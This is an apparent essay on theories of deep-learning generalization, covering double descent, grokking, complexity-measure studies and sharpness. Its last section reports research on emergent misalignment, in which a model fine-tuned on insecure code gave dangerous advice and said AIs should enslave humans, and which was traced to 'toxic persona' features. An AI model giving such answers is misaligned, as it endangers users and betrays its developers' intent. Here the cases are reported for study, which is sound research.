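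One argument for starting with data is that theories of the learning process have become sophisticated but still explain little about leading language models, so the complexity they miss may be in the text. For example, writing Python is closer to writing Ruby than to designing a jet turbine, but no theory can measure these similarities from the three tasks' loss functions. Still, the failure of theories of the learning process is weak evidence that a theory of data will succeed.

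In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue that any theory of deep learning must include a property they call compositional sparsity. A function has this property if we can build it from a reasonable number of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. Deep networks can represent such functions with relatively few parameters. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, the group's formulas give about 1,000 parameters for a deep network of the right shape and 10 billion for a network with one hidden layer, ignoring constant factors.

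The group also proves that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. The property is therefore almost certain to hold for real tasks, but it also holds for ciphers, and good ciphers are designed so that nobody can learn them from examples. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 1986 proof that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn all such functions from inputs and outputs alone. Compositional sparsity therefore cannot explain why networks learn some tasks, such as recognising frogs, and fail at others, such as breaking codes.

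They suggest that training data often contain the intermediate steps as well as the answer, as in a worked calculation. A learner that has examples of each simple step can learn the whole function. This claim about data is more informative because it distinguishes tasks that come with worked steps from tasks that don't.

The opposing view is that data structure explains nothing without a learner that can use it. The lazy networks, for example, failed on the hierarchical grammar despite its structure. The theorem that rules out learning from arbitrary data is also as much about the learner as about the data.

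Simon and colleagues think a theory needs both parts. They point out that images and sounds share power-law spectra, that word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and that both images and text have hierarchies. This shared structure would partly explain why one training method works on such different kinds of data. They also ask which few statistics of a dataset a model learns from, and whether these are the same for every model.

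Levine and Weiss have shown that, for simple denoisers, the statistics of the data that matter depend on the denoiser. A linear denoiser generates the same distribution of images from any two datasets with the same averages and covariances. A polynomial denoiser of degree 3 also depends on higher moments, up to the sixth. A theorist therefore has to choose a class of learners before deciding which properties of the data to measure. This favours the view that a theory needs an account of both the data and the learner, and it suggests developing the two together.

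## Double descent, grokking and the list of facts to be explained

Theorists who study the data and the learner together still have to decide what their theory should explain. They can list the facts that any adequate theory must account for, but it is hard to choose which facts belong on the list. Two strange effects, double descent and grokking, are the hardest to decide on.

### Seven constraints

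Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, set out seven constraints on a theory of generalization:

1. It must explain in one way why a network generalizes on real data and memorizes random data.
2. It must explain why wider or deeper networks often generalize better.
3. It must apply to the network that training produced, without compression, added noise or infinite width.
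4. The generalization gap it predicts must shrink as the training set grows.
5. It must cover networks whose training stopped early as well as those trained to the end.
6. It must work for full-batch training as well as minibatches.
7. It must not rely on details, such as a particular activation function, that networks can do without.

Constraint 1 comes from the random-label experiment, and constraints 2 to 4 come from Nagarajan and Kolter. The central fact in the list is the generalization gap of networks with more weights than examples. A theory could therefore satisfy all seven constraints without predicting a loss or describing what any network computes. Constraint 3 rules out most compression bounds and the neural tangent kernel, and would rule out any effective theory that relies on an infinite limit.

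Chatterjee and Zielinski think their own theory, coherent gradients, satisfies the list, though parts of it need more work. In their simplest case, a linear model learns from four examples. Each example has one feature of its own and one that all four share. The four gradients add up along the shared feature, so its weight grows four times as fast as the others. Training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each private one, so the model's output on a new example is 80 percent of the correct value. Without the shared feature, the gradients have nothing in common and the model can only memorize.

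They considered requiring a single explanation for both models with fewer weights than training examples and models with more, but left this out because double descent made it seem hard to satisfy.

### What successful networks have in common

Simon and colleagues collect what they call universal phenomena, which appear across many architectures, datasets and tasks. Convolutional networks and transformers classify images about equally well given the same compute, data and training recipe. Networks that start from different weights or train on different tasks often form similar internal representations. Vision and language models also become more alike as the language models improve.

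Simon and colleagues argue that behaviour shared by many systems should have a simple explanation, because it should depend only on what those systems have in common. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far the convergence extends, and that the answer depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

This list prioritizes facts about networks that work well in practice. It includes neither double descent nor grokking. Simon and colleagues expect a mature theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases.

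### Double descent

According to older textbooks, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. It falls while the model is too simple for the data, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a curve where the error peaks roughly when the model can just fit every training example, then falls again as the model keeps growing.

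Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same curve in modern networks in 2019. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a typical set-up in which ResNet-18 networks are trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data, with 15 percent of the training labels made wrong. The second descent can appear both as the network gets wider and during a single long training run.

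Linear regression is enough to show where the peak comes from. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) fixes the number of features and varies the number of examples, n. Suppose there are 100 features, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The true weights have squares that add up to 1, and each label includes noise with a variance of 0.25. If we always choose the perfect fit with the smallest norm, or the least-squares fit when no perfect one exists, the average squared error against the noise-free answer is

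(1 − n/100) + 0.25n/(99 − n) for n below 99

25/(n − 101) for n above 101

| Examples | Average error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 2.60 |
| 110 | 2.78 |
| 200 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 90 examples, the model does worse than it did with 50, and worse than always answering zero, which would give an error of 1. Near 100 examples, very few settings of the weights fit the data, and fitting the noise takes very large weights. With far fewer examples, many settings fit, and the one with the smallest weights does fairly little harm. With far more, the noise averages out. Widening a model while keeping the data fixed also takes it through a point where very few settings fit.

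Wilson uses simple models like this to argue that double descent is neither new nor specific to deep learning, and traces it back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989. Wilson attributes the second descent to larger models' stronger bias toward simple solutions, and measures this with the effective dimensionality:

N = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

The λᵢ are the curvatures of the loss in different directions, and α is a constant. A direction adds about 1 to N if the data determine it firmly and about 0 if they don't. In both a ResNet-18 and a linear model, N rose until the models could fit the training data, then fell along with the test loss.

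Wilson makes the same case for benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels perfectly and still does reasonably well on new data. A Gaussian process, a kernel method that learns no features, fitted CIFAR-10 with some labels altered. Its accuracy declined steadily as the share of altered labels grew, as the networks' accuracy had in the random-label experiment.

This argument is convincing for double descent. Linear regression also shows double descent, so a theory of deep learning deserves little credit for explaining it, although ruling it out would count against the theory.

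### A million steps of division

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with about 400,000 weights on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. It solved nearly all the training problems within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only at around step 1,000,000. The test loss also showed double descent, since it fell at first, rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell again.

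The time networks took to generalize grew quickly as the training set shrank. When networks learning to combine shuffles of five cards were trained on 25 to 30 percent of the pairs, each 1 percent cut in the training data lengthened the median time by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, five cuts would make it five to eight times as long. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes to training. But the million-step run used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with two of the explanations that followed.

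### Three explanations of the delay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute the delay to large starting weights. For each weight norm, they minimized the training loss and then measured the test loss. The training loss was near zero for every norm above a certain size, while the test loss was lowest at an intermediate norm. A network that starts with a norm w₀ well above this best value, w*, quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. After that, only weight decay moves it, by shrinking the weights at a rate γ, so the delay is

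t ≈ ln(w₀/w*) / γ

Halving the weight decay should double the delay. In a test with a teacher network and a student network whose starting weights were twice the usual size, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to the weight decay. Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on ordinary data by enlarging the starting weights and using small training sets, such as 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They nearly eliminated it on an arithmetic task by holding the weight norm fixed at a small value.

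*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways a network can get the training examples right: memorizing them, or using a general method such as the wave algorithm for modular addition. Gradient descent finds the memorizing circuit first because the general one takes longer to learn. The loss rewards confident answers, which need large weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights. So the network gradually shifts towards the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that gives more confidence for the same weight norm.

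The squared weight norm that a general method needs doesn't depend on the number of examples, but memorizing needs a larger norm with each one. If the general method needs a squared norm of 900 and memorizing needs 0.6 per example, memorizing needs less than the general method below 1,500 examples and more above. Weight decay favors the method with the smaller norm, so a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than this critical number. The strength of the weight decay should not affect the critical number, because it applies to both methods alike.

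Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained transformers on all the pairs, then continued on a small subset. When the subset was too small, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The drop was sharp and came at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. Near that size, they also looked for networks that would settle at an intermediate test accuracy, which their theory allowed but did not require. At least 6 of 200 runs did so, and one of these ended with a test accuracy of 83 percent.

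*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay in grokking to late feature learning. A lazy network first fits the training data with its initial features, as kernel regression would. If those features suit the task poorly, the fit doesn't generalize, and the test loss falls only when the features slowly change.

Kumar and colleagues' main example is a label that depends on the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. A kernel needs on the order of D² examples to learn it, but a network that learns features needs only about D. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constant factors. They expected grokking when the number of training examples was between these two amounts, and found it.

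They could also control the delay by changing the output multiplier. A larger multiplier, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay, and a small enough one removed it. The same adjustment removed grokking from the transformer that Nanda's group had studied. In another test, they used the principal components of the starting kernel as labels. The network generalized immediately on the largest component, grokked on the 70th, and never generalized on the 100th.

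### Comparing the three

All three explanations led to predictions that came true. Ungrokking is the most impressive because nobody had reported it before, and neither rival explanation gives an obvious reason for a network to lose a solution it already has. It resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills when it trains on new data, except that Varma and colleagues only removed some of the old data. Their theory predicted that a sharp threshold exists and what it depends on, but not its value.

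Kumar and colleagues have the best evidence against the other two accounts. They trained a two-layer network on arithmetic modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm increased. Shrinking weights therefore cannot be the general cause of grokking. They also kept the enlarged starting weights that Liu and colleagues had used on MNIST and removed the delay by rescaling only the output. This suggests that large starting weights matter because they make training lazy.

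Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because it depends on weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, which would explain why networks without weight decay still grok, but more slowly. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Late feature learning, which the lazy-to-rich account uses to explain grokking, cannot be the only cause. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in Gaussian processes and in linear regression, which has no features to learn. They suggest that grokking is possible in any model whose search for a solution is guided by both error and complexity.

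The explanations may be partly compatible. Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit develops slowly, and a lazy start would be one reason. Efficiency would explain why training eventually favors that circuit and why this depends on the amount of data. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports part of this combination with a formal analysis of a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads to the rich one. In its analysis, weight decay can trigger or speed up the slow phase. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

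### Counting prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar question whether these effects deserve so much attention. By June 2025, the papers that introduced double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis had 7,272 citations in total. According to that last hypothesis, a large network contains a small one that would learn just as well alone. The standard way to find the small network is to train the large one first, which limits the idea's practical use.

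Double descent doesn't generally appear in scaling studies of language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar think this may be because of ordinary safeguards such as early stopping. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also reports that the peak is not universal and gets stronger with more label noise. Grokking mostly occurs on small artificial datasets or with greatly enlarged starting weights. As of mid-2025, Jeffares and van der Schaar knew of no successful attempt to observe standard grokking in a realistic setting.

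Kumar and colleagues note that with unlimited data, the training loss tracks the test loss throughout, so there can be no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Language model pretraining is close to this case, because models see much of their text only once or a few times. Grokking would be more likely in fine-tuning, where a model may see a small dataset many times.

Jeffares and van der Schaar also object to the quality of many explanations. They distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which fit one effect after the fact, from broad theories that also apply elsewhere. To parody the narrow kind, they counted the prime numbers among a network's weights. The count tracked test performance through both double descent and grokking without using any test labels. Their mock explanation was that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data make training favour prime weights. A researcher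 who believed it might try, without success, to improve networks by controlling the number of primes.

Such a match is easy to find. A double-descent curve goes down, up and down again. If an unrelated quantity is equally likely to rise or fall in each of these three stretches, it has a one in eight chance of matching the curve in all three. Someone who tries 100 quantities should find about a dozen that match.

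Ungrokking shows that the efficiency account is better than this, because nothing about primes would lead anyone to expect a sharp loss of accuracy below a certain amount of data. It is less clear how broadly the account applies. Varma and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why networks generalize when they could memorize. But the small Inception network in the random-label experiment generalized well even without weight decay, so this explanation again depends on the untested effect of gradient descent. Varma and colleagues also point out that language models probably contain many circuits of varying speed and efficiency, in which case there would be no single sharp transition.

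### What an odd case can refute

Rare effects can still test broad theories, as Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves argue. If the U-shaped curve were a general law, developers would have no reason to keep enlarging a model once its test error started to rise. One clear case of a second descent is enough to refute that law, even if the peak never appears in a commercial model. Similarly, one small network that grokked while its weights grew refuted the general claim that weights shrink during grokking.

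Grokking is also hard to explain with coherent gradients. In the informal version of the theory, a network starts with no generalization gap, and the gap can widen whenever the weights move in a direction that only a few examples support. In grokking, the gap widens and later closes. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe weight decay as a background force that pulls weights towards zero unless many examples push against it, and this could close the gap. But the million-step run had no weight decay, so the theory would need some other force to explain it. Their fifth constraint is that a theory must explain why early stopping works, but stopping that run early would have produced a network that got most unseen division problems wrong.

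Supporters of a broad theory could reply that grokking lies outside its limits, since Simon and colleagues expect failures in small, handcrafted cases. That defence is ad hoc unless they state the limits before the test. Kumar and colleagues offer one limit that researchers can check in advance. The delay in generalisation should disappear if a network has plenty of data or if its features change from the start.

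## The contest among measures of generalization

Researchers can test theories of generalization on unusual cases such as grokking and double descent. They can also compare theories on ordinary networks, because many theories identify one quantity, called a complexity measure or generalization measure, that should be small when the generalization gap is small.

The candidate measures come from different ideas about how networks avoid memorizing. If large weights let a network fit noise, the generalization gap should grow with the weight norm. If a network has to move far from its starting weights to memorize, the gap should grow with that distance. If the right answer's score exceeds the others by a wide margin, small differences between training examples and new ones should be less likely to change the prediction. In a flat solution, the loss barely rises when the weights change slightly,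 so a rough description of the weights is enough, which is the idea behind the PAC-Bayes bounds.

### Ten thousand networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They used three choices each of batch size, dropout (switching off random neurons during training), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer, which gave 2,187 combinations. They trained a network with each combination on CIFAR-10, repeated the experiment five times, and ran it once on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

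They stopped every run at about the same training loss. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap.

The basic score is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the networks two at a time. A pair counts as +1 if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and as −1 if it has the smaller gap. The score is the average over all pairs, so random guessing gives 0 on average, and a measure that orders 75 percent of the pairs correctly gets 0.5.

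A measure can do fairly well on this score for a trivial reason. Jiang and colleagues calculated that one that registers only a network's depth, and guesses between networks of equal depth, would score 0.362. They therefore added a controlled score, which compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter and then averages over all seven. The depth-only measure scores just 0.11 on it. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, where a positive number means that a larger value goes with a larger gap (for the margin, a smaller one):

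| Measure | All pairs | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The winning measure depends on how far the weights can move in the worst direction, relative to their size, before the training error exceeds 10 percent. Its controlled score means it ordered about 76 percent of the pairs correctly. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ranked the networks by their true gaps plus a random error of about 2 percentage points. This ranking's controlled score was 0.487, slightly below sharpness, but it did much better over all pairs, scoring 0.714.

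The spectral bound, which uses the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, was worse than guessing for all seven hyperparameters. Distance from the starting weights also ranked networks the wrong way round. The correlation was negative even among networks trained without weight decay, so the result can't be due only to weight decay pulling the weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values.

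### What an average can hide

Suppose we test two measures on five changes to a network and record the percentage of pairs that each one orders correctly. These numbers are invented:

| Change | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller batches | 95 | 70 |
| Higher learning rate | 95 | 70 |
| More weight decay | 95 | 70 |
| From 2 to 4 layers | 95 | 70 |
| From 4 to 8 layers | 0 | 65 |
| Average | 76 | 69 |

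Measure A has the better average, but it is wrong every time a network goes from four layers to eight. If A were the reason networks generalize, it should not fail completely on that change. B is less accurate on most changes, but it predicts the right direction for all of them.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore judged measures by their worst result. The study tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN in about 1.6 million comparisons. Each setting compared ten networks trained before a single change, such as a change in depth or in the number of training examples, with ten trained after it. This gave 100 pairs, and the study discarded those whose generalization gaps differed by no more than the sampling noise.

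Each of the 24 measures was wrong on every pair in at least one setting, so by the worst-case standard none of them did better than chance.

That standard is harsh, since a measure fails it by doing badly in a single setting. But when the depth changed, many measures failed in most settings. One of the better flatness measures did well when networks went from three layers to four and failed completely when they went from four to five. Most of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90 percent of the settings.

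Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although a few bounds based on weight norms sometimes grew with more data while the real gap shrank. The effect of width was almost impossible to test, because just 328 of the 4,000 settings in which only the width changed produced a difference larger than the noise. Jiang's group had not filtered out pairs whose difference was within the noise, and including them can distort the scores considerably.

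Even the average scores differed between the two studies. The winning measure of 2019 had scored 0.824 on changes in depth, but in the new study no measure averaged much better than chance on such changes on CIFAR-10. Most of Jiang's networks used dropout and Dziugaite's did not, and the two studies also used different hyperparameter ranges. A measure's score therefore depends on which networks the researchers train. In both studies, though, the path norm and some flatness measures did well on average, and spectral measures did badly.

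### A competition with hidden networks

A researcher who knows the test results can adjust a measure until it fits them. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest designed to prevent this. Contestants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number that was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. They could develop the program on four sets of networks, but the final ranking used four other sets that they never saw. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) reports 550 networks in all, trained on six image datasets to at least 99 percent training accuracy.

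The organisers scored each measure from 0 to 100 on how much it helped to tell which of two networks had the larger generalization gap, beyond what some of their hyperparameters already revealed. They tried different pairs of hyperparameters and kept the lowest result, so that a measure could not win by tracking only the networks' depth.

Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe the winning entry in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. It combined a measure of how tightly the network's internal representations of each class cluster together with a measure of how well the network classifies blends of two training images from the same class. It averaged 22.9 on the hidden sets, with 44.0 for networks trained on pictures of flowers and 9.2 for networks trained on pictures of clothing. It scored zero on the public CIFAR-10 networks but 25.9 on hidden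 CIFAR-10 networks with a different architecture. A sharpness measure from the 2019 study scored 1.8 on the public CIFAR-10 networks and 15.9 on the SVHN ones.

Scores on the development sets were a poor guide to the final ranking. Of the three measures Natekar and Sharma submitted, the one that won had the lowest development average. Their best measure in development fell from 31.6 to 13.9 on the hidden sets. The runner-up's measure, which was based on how well networks perform on altered training images, fell from about 39 to 10. According to Mouton, the organisers found that such measures overfit easily, because an alteration that is informative for one dataset may not be for another.

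After the competition, another group had an image generator produce artificial test images and measured each network's accuracy on them. This method scored 50.9 on the development sets, higher than any of the entries. Mouton objects that it is hardly a complexity measure, since it doesn't link generalization to any property of the network. Nagarajan also reports very precise estimates of test performance from unlabelled examples, without using a complexity measure. Both methods predict test performance well, but the contest was meant to find an explanation for generalization.

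### Changing the sharpness without changing the network

Flatness had the best average in 2019, but its simplest version is flawed. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed mathematically that one can make a solution much sharper without changing any of its predictions.

Consider a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = v × max(0, ux), trained on a single example with input 1 and label 1. Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the two versions must generalize equally well. But their sharpness, measured as the largest curvature of the loss, can differ. If the loss is half the squared error, the sharpness at a perfect fit is u² + v², which is 2 when both weights are 1 and 100.01 when u is 10 and v is 0.1, about 50 times as large.

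*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) corrects for this by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the curvature along v rises from 1 to 100 while v² falls from 1 to 0.01, so their product stays at 1. The winning measure of 2019 also took the size of the weights into account, which may be partly why it beat the original sharpness bound, by 0.516 to 0.398.

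In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested corrected sharpness measures on more modern networks, mostly transformers. They trained some from scratch and fine-tuned others, including CLIP, which matches images with text, and the language model BERT. Sharpness correlated poorly with generalization. It tracked training settings such as the learning rate, which are associated with better generalization in some setups and worse in others. This is plausible because, at the edge of stability, the learning rate determines the level at which ordinary sharpness settles.

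In several cases, the sharper networks did better on data from a different source. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) confirms this for CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, but also reports that sharpness measured layer by layer correlates with the performance of blends of the original and fine-tuned weights.

Training methods designed to find flat solutions can improve test performance, as Andriushchenko's group acknowledges, so flatness, or something that comes with it, probably helps in some settings. But *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that on artificial tasks both sharp and flat networks can generalize perfectly, so flatness cannot be a general requirement. The paper suggests that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and some tasks need a complex function.

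### A compression phase that came from the activation function

The information bottleneck theory failed in a different way. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed that training has two phases. The hidden layers first gain information about the labels, then lose information about the inputs over a much longer phase. They attributed this compression to the randomness of SGD and argued that it explained why networks generalize. They observed both phases in a small network whose neurons used tanh, an activation function that levels off at −1 and 1.

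To estimate the information, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin its activation fell into. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed how this binning can produce compression by itself. Suppose a neuron with a single weight receives eight equally likely inputs: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and their negatives. With a weight of 1, tanh puts them in eight different bins, so the bin carries 3 bits of information about the input. With a weight of 10, every activation is very close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are used and the information drops to 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information falls.

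ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, does not level off for large inputs. In the same example, the four negative inputs share a bin and the four positive ones remain separate, so the result is 2 bits at either weight. Saxe's group found no compression phase in ReLU networks, or in linear networks that generalized well. It did find one in tanh networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness.

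Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed how Saxe's group had estimated the information, and later researchers using other estimators found compression in some ReLU networks, so the theory could still be right about some networks. But its central prediction depended on a detail that networks don't need, which violates the last of Chatterjee and Zielinski's seven constraints.

### A new theory in 2026

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) offer a theory based on the tangent kernel. Unlike the original kernel theory, it allows the kernel to change during training, so it also covers networks that learn features.

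Suppose a buyer tastes two identical mangoes and labels one of them 1 (good) and the other 0 (bad). The network has to give both the same score, and training moves that score to 0.5. The remaining errors are equal and opposite, so their effects on the weights cancel. Training can't remove them, and they can't affect the score of any other mango. Litman and Guo call the set of all such error patterns the reservoir. The signal channel is their term for the patterns that training can reduce. Label noise is harmless if it ends up in the reservoir.

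Some noise does get into the signal channel, but they argue that minibatch training suppresses most of it. A real pattern pushes the outputs in the same direction at every step, while noise pushes them in random directions that mostly cancel. Over 100 times as many steps, steady pushes move the outputs about 100 times as far, and random pushes only about 10 times as far.

They prove that, with a squared loss, the changes in the test outputs follow exactly from the changes in the training outputs. In an experiment, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165, even though the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size. The experiment confirms that the calculation works in a network that learns features, but it is a weak test of why networks generalize. The formula uses the kernel between the training and test examples throughout the run,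 so it does not predict the outputs in advance. The theorem also holds for any labels, including random ones.

The theory takes more of a risk with a new training rule. If noise in the signal channel causes the gap, blocking it should improve generalization. The rule updates a weight only if

μ² > σ²/(b − 1)

where μ is the average of the weight's gradient over a batch of b examples and σ² is its variance. In a batch of 33 with a variance of 0.16, the threshold is 0.005. An average gradient of 0.1 passes, because its square is 0.01, and one of 0.05 does not. Litman and Guo report that the rule makes grokking five times faster and improves fine-tuning on noisy human preferences. These are useful results, but the rule resembles the idea behind coherent gradients, that training should follow directions many examples agree on, so its success supports both theories.

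### Ruling out a measure and finding a cause

Contests like these are good for ruling out measures. The spectral bound was supposed to be small for networks that generalize well, but it was usually large. Its supporters could restrict the claim to other kinds of networks, though they would have to say which ones. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) and other work show that no measure can be tight in every setting, so such a restriction is reasonable in principle.

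A measure can win a contest without explaining why networks generalize. Over all pairs in the 2019 study, the spectral bound with its ranking reversed would have scored 0.537 and beaten sharpness. That score would not have shown that stretching the inputs more makes a network generalize. Most of the bound's predictive power came from its correlation with depth, and deeper networks in that study had smaller generalization gaps.

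Jiang's group tried to exclude such cases by holding hyperparameters fixed, but for practical reasons they fixed at most two of the seven at a time, so a measure that passes could still share a cause with the generalization gap. A more direct test would change only the measure. Dziugaite and colleagues apply this reasoning to the weight norm of a linear classifier, which appears in a valid bound on the classifier's error. Doubling all the weights after training doubles the norm but leaves every prediction unchanged. The norm can predict generalization well because the data and the training method together determine it, but it does not cause the classifier to generalize.

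Researchers can rarely change one measure of a deep network without changing others. For example, they can add a penalty for sharpness to the loss, but the penalty also changes the path of training and may produce a network that differs in many other ways. If that network generalizes better, its flatness is one of several possible reasons.

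## Emergent misalignment and what alignment needs from theory

The measures in those contests all concern new examples from the same source as the training data. Alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend, also depends on what a model does with inputs quite unlike its training data. A discovery in early 2025 showed that researchers could badly misjudge this behavior.

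### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asks for code and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80 percent of new tasks, as expected. But its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. It advised a bored user to look for expired pills in the medicine cabinet, suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband, and wrote that AIs should enslave humans.

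The group called this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that Betley's group chose the eight after seeing which gave interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 pre-registered questions was 6 percent.

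Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for educational purposes. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The experiment with requested code is the most informative, because the code is identical to that in the original experiment and only the apparent motive differs. Betley's group therefore suspects that the model generalizes from the intent behind the assistant's answers.

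Emergent misalignment doesn't require training on code either. The group told a model to be evil and had it generate 14,927 number sequences, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences with the instruction removed. The fine-tuned model was again misaligned, most strongly when questions were formatted like the training examples.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before publication found emergent misalignment highly unexpected. Evans, who led the research, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory or conceptual argument that predicted it. It does not seem to be a form of grokking, since the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports that removing weight decay made no difference and that misalignment levelled off when training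 continued past one pass through the data.

### Villains in the training text

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

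They propose that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that makes the bad answers more likely, and the model then shows the character's other behaviour too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

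If the characters come from pretraining, changing the pretraining text might protect a model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this with four models whose pretraining text differed in how it portrayed AI, and all four still became misaligned after fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence against the persona account, since a model can learn about villains from stories that have nothing to do with AI.

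### Why not learn only the bad code?

A model could fit the training data by writing insecure code and staying helpful otherwise. Evans suggests that such an assistant would be a strange character, rarely found in pretraining text, so a generally malicious assistant fits more naturally.

Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in 2026. They obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers outside the training topic. Random disturbances damaged the general solution less, and it reached a lower loss for weights of the same size, which is the sense of efficiency that Varma and colleagues used to explain grokking. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule instead. None of their schedules gave clearly better behaviour at the same training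 loss, though they tested only one model and one dataset.

The comparison is valuable because it measures an inductive bias that others had only argued about. But Soligo's group made the comparison after the effect was known, and they had to train both solutions first.

### Objections from 2026

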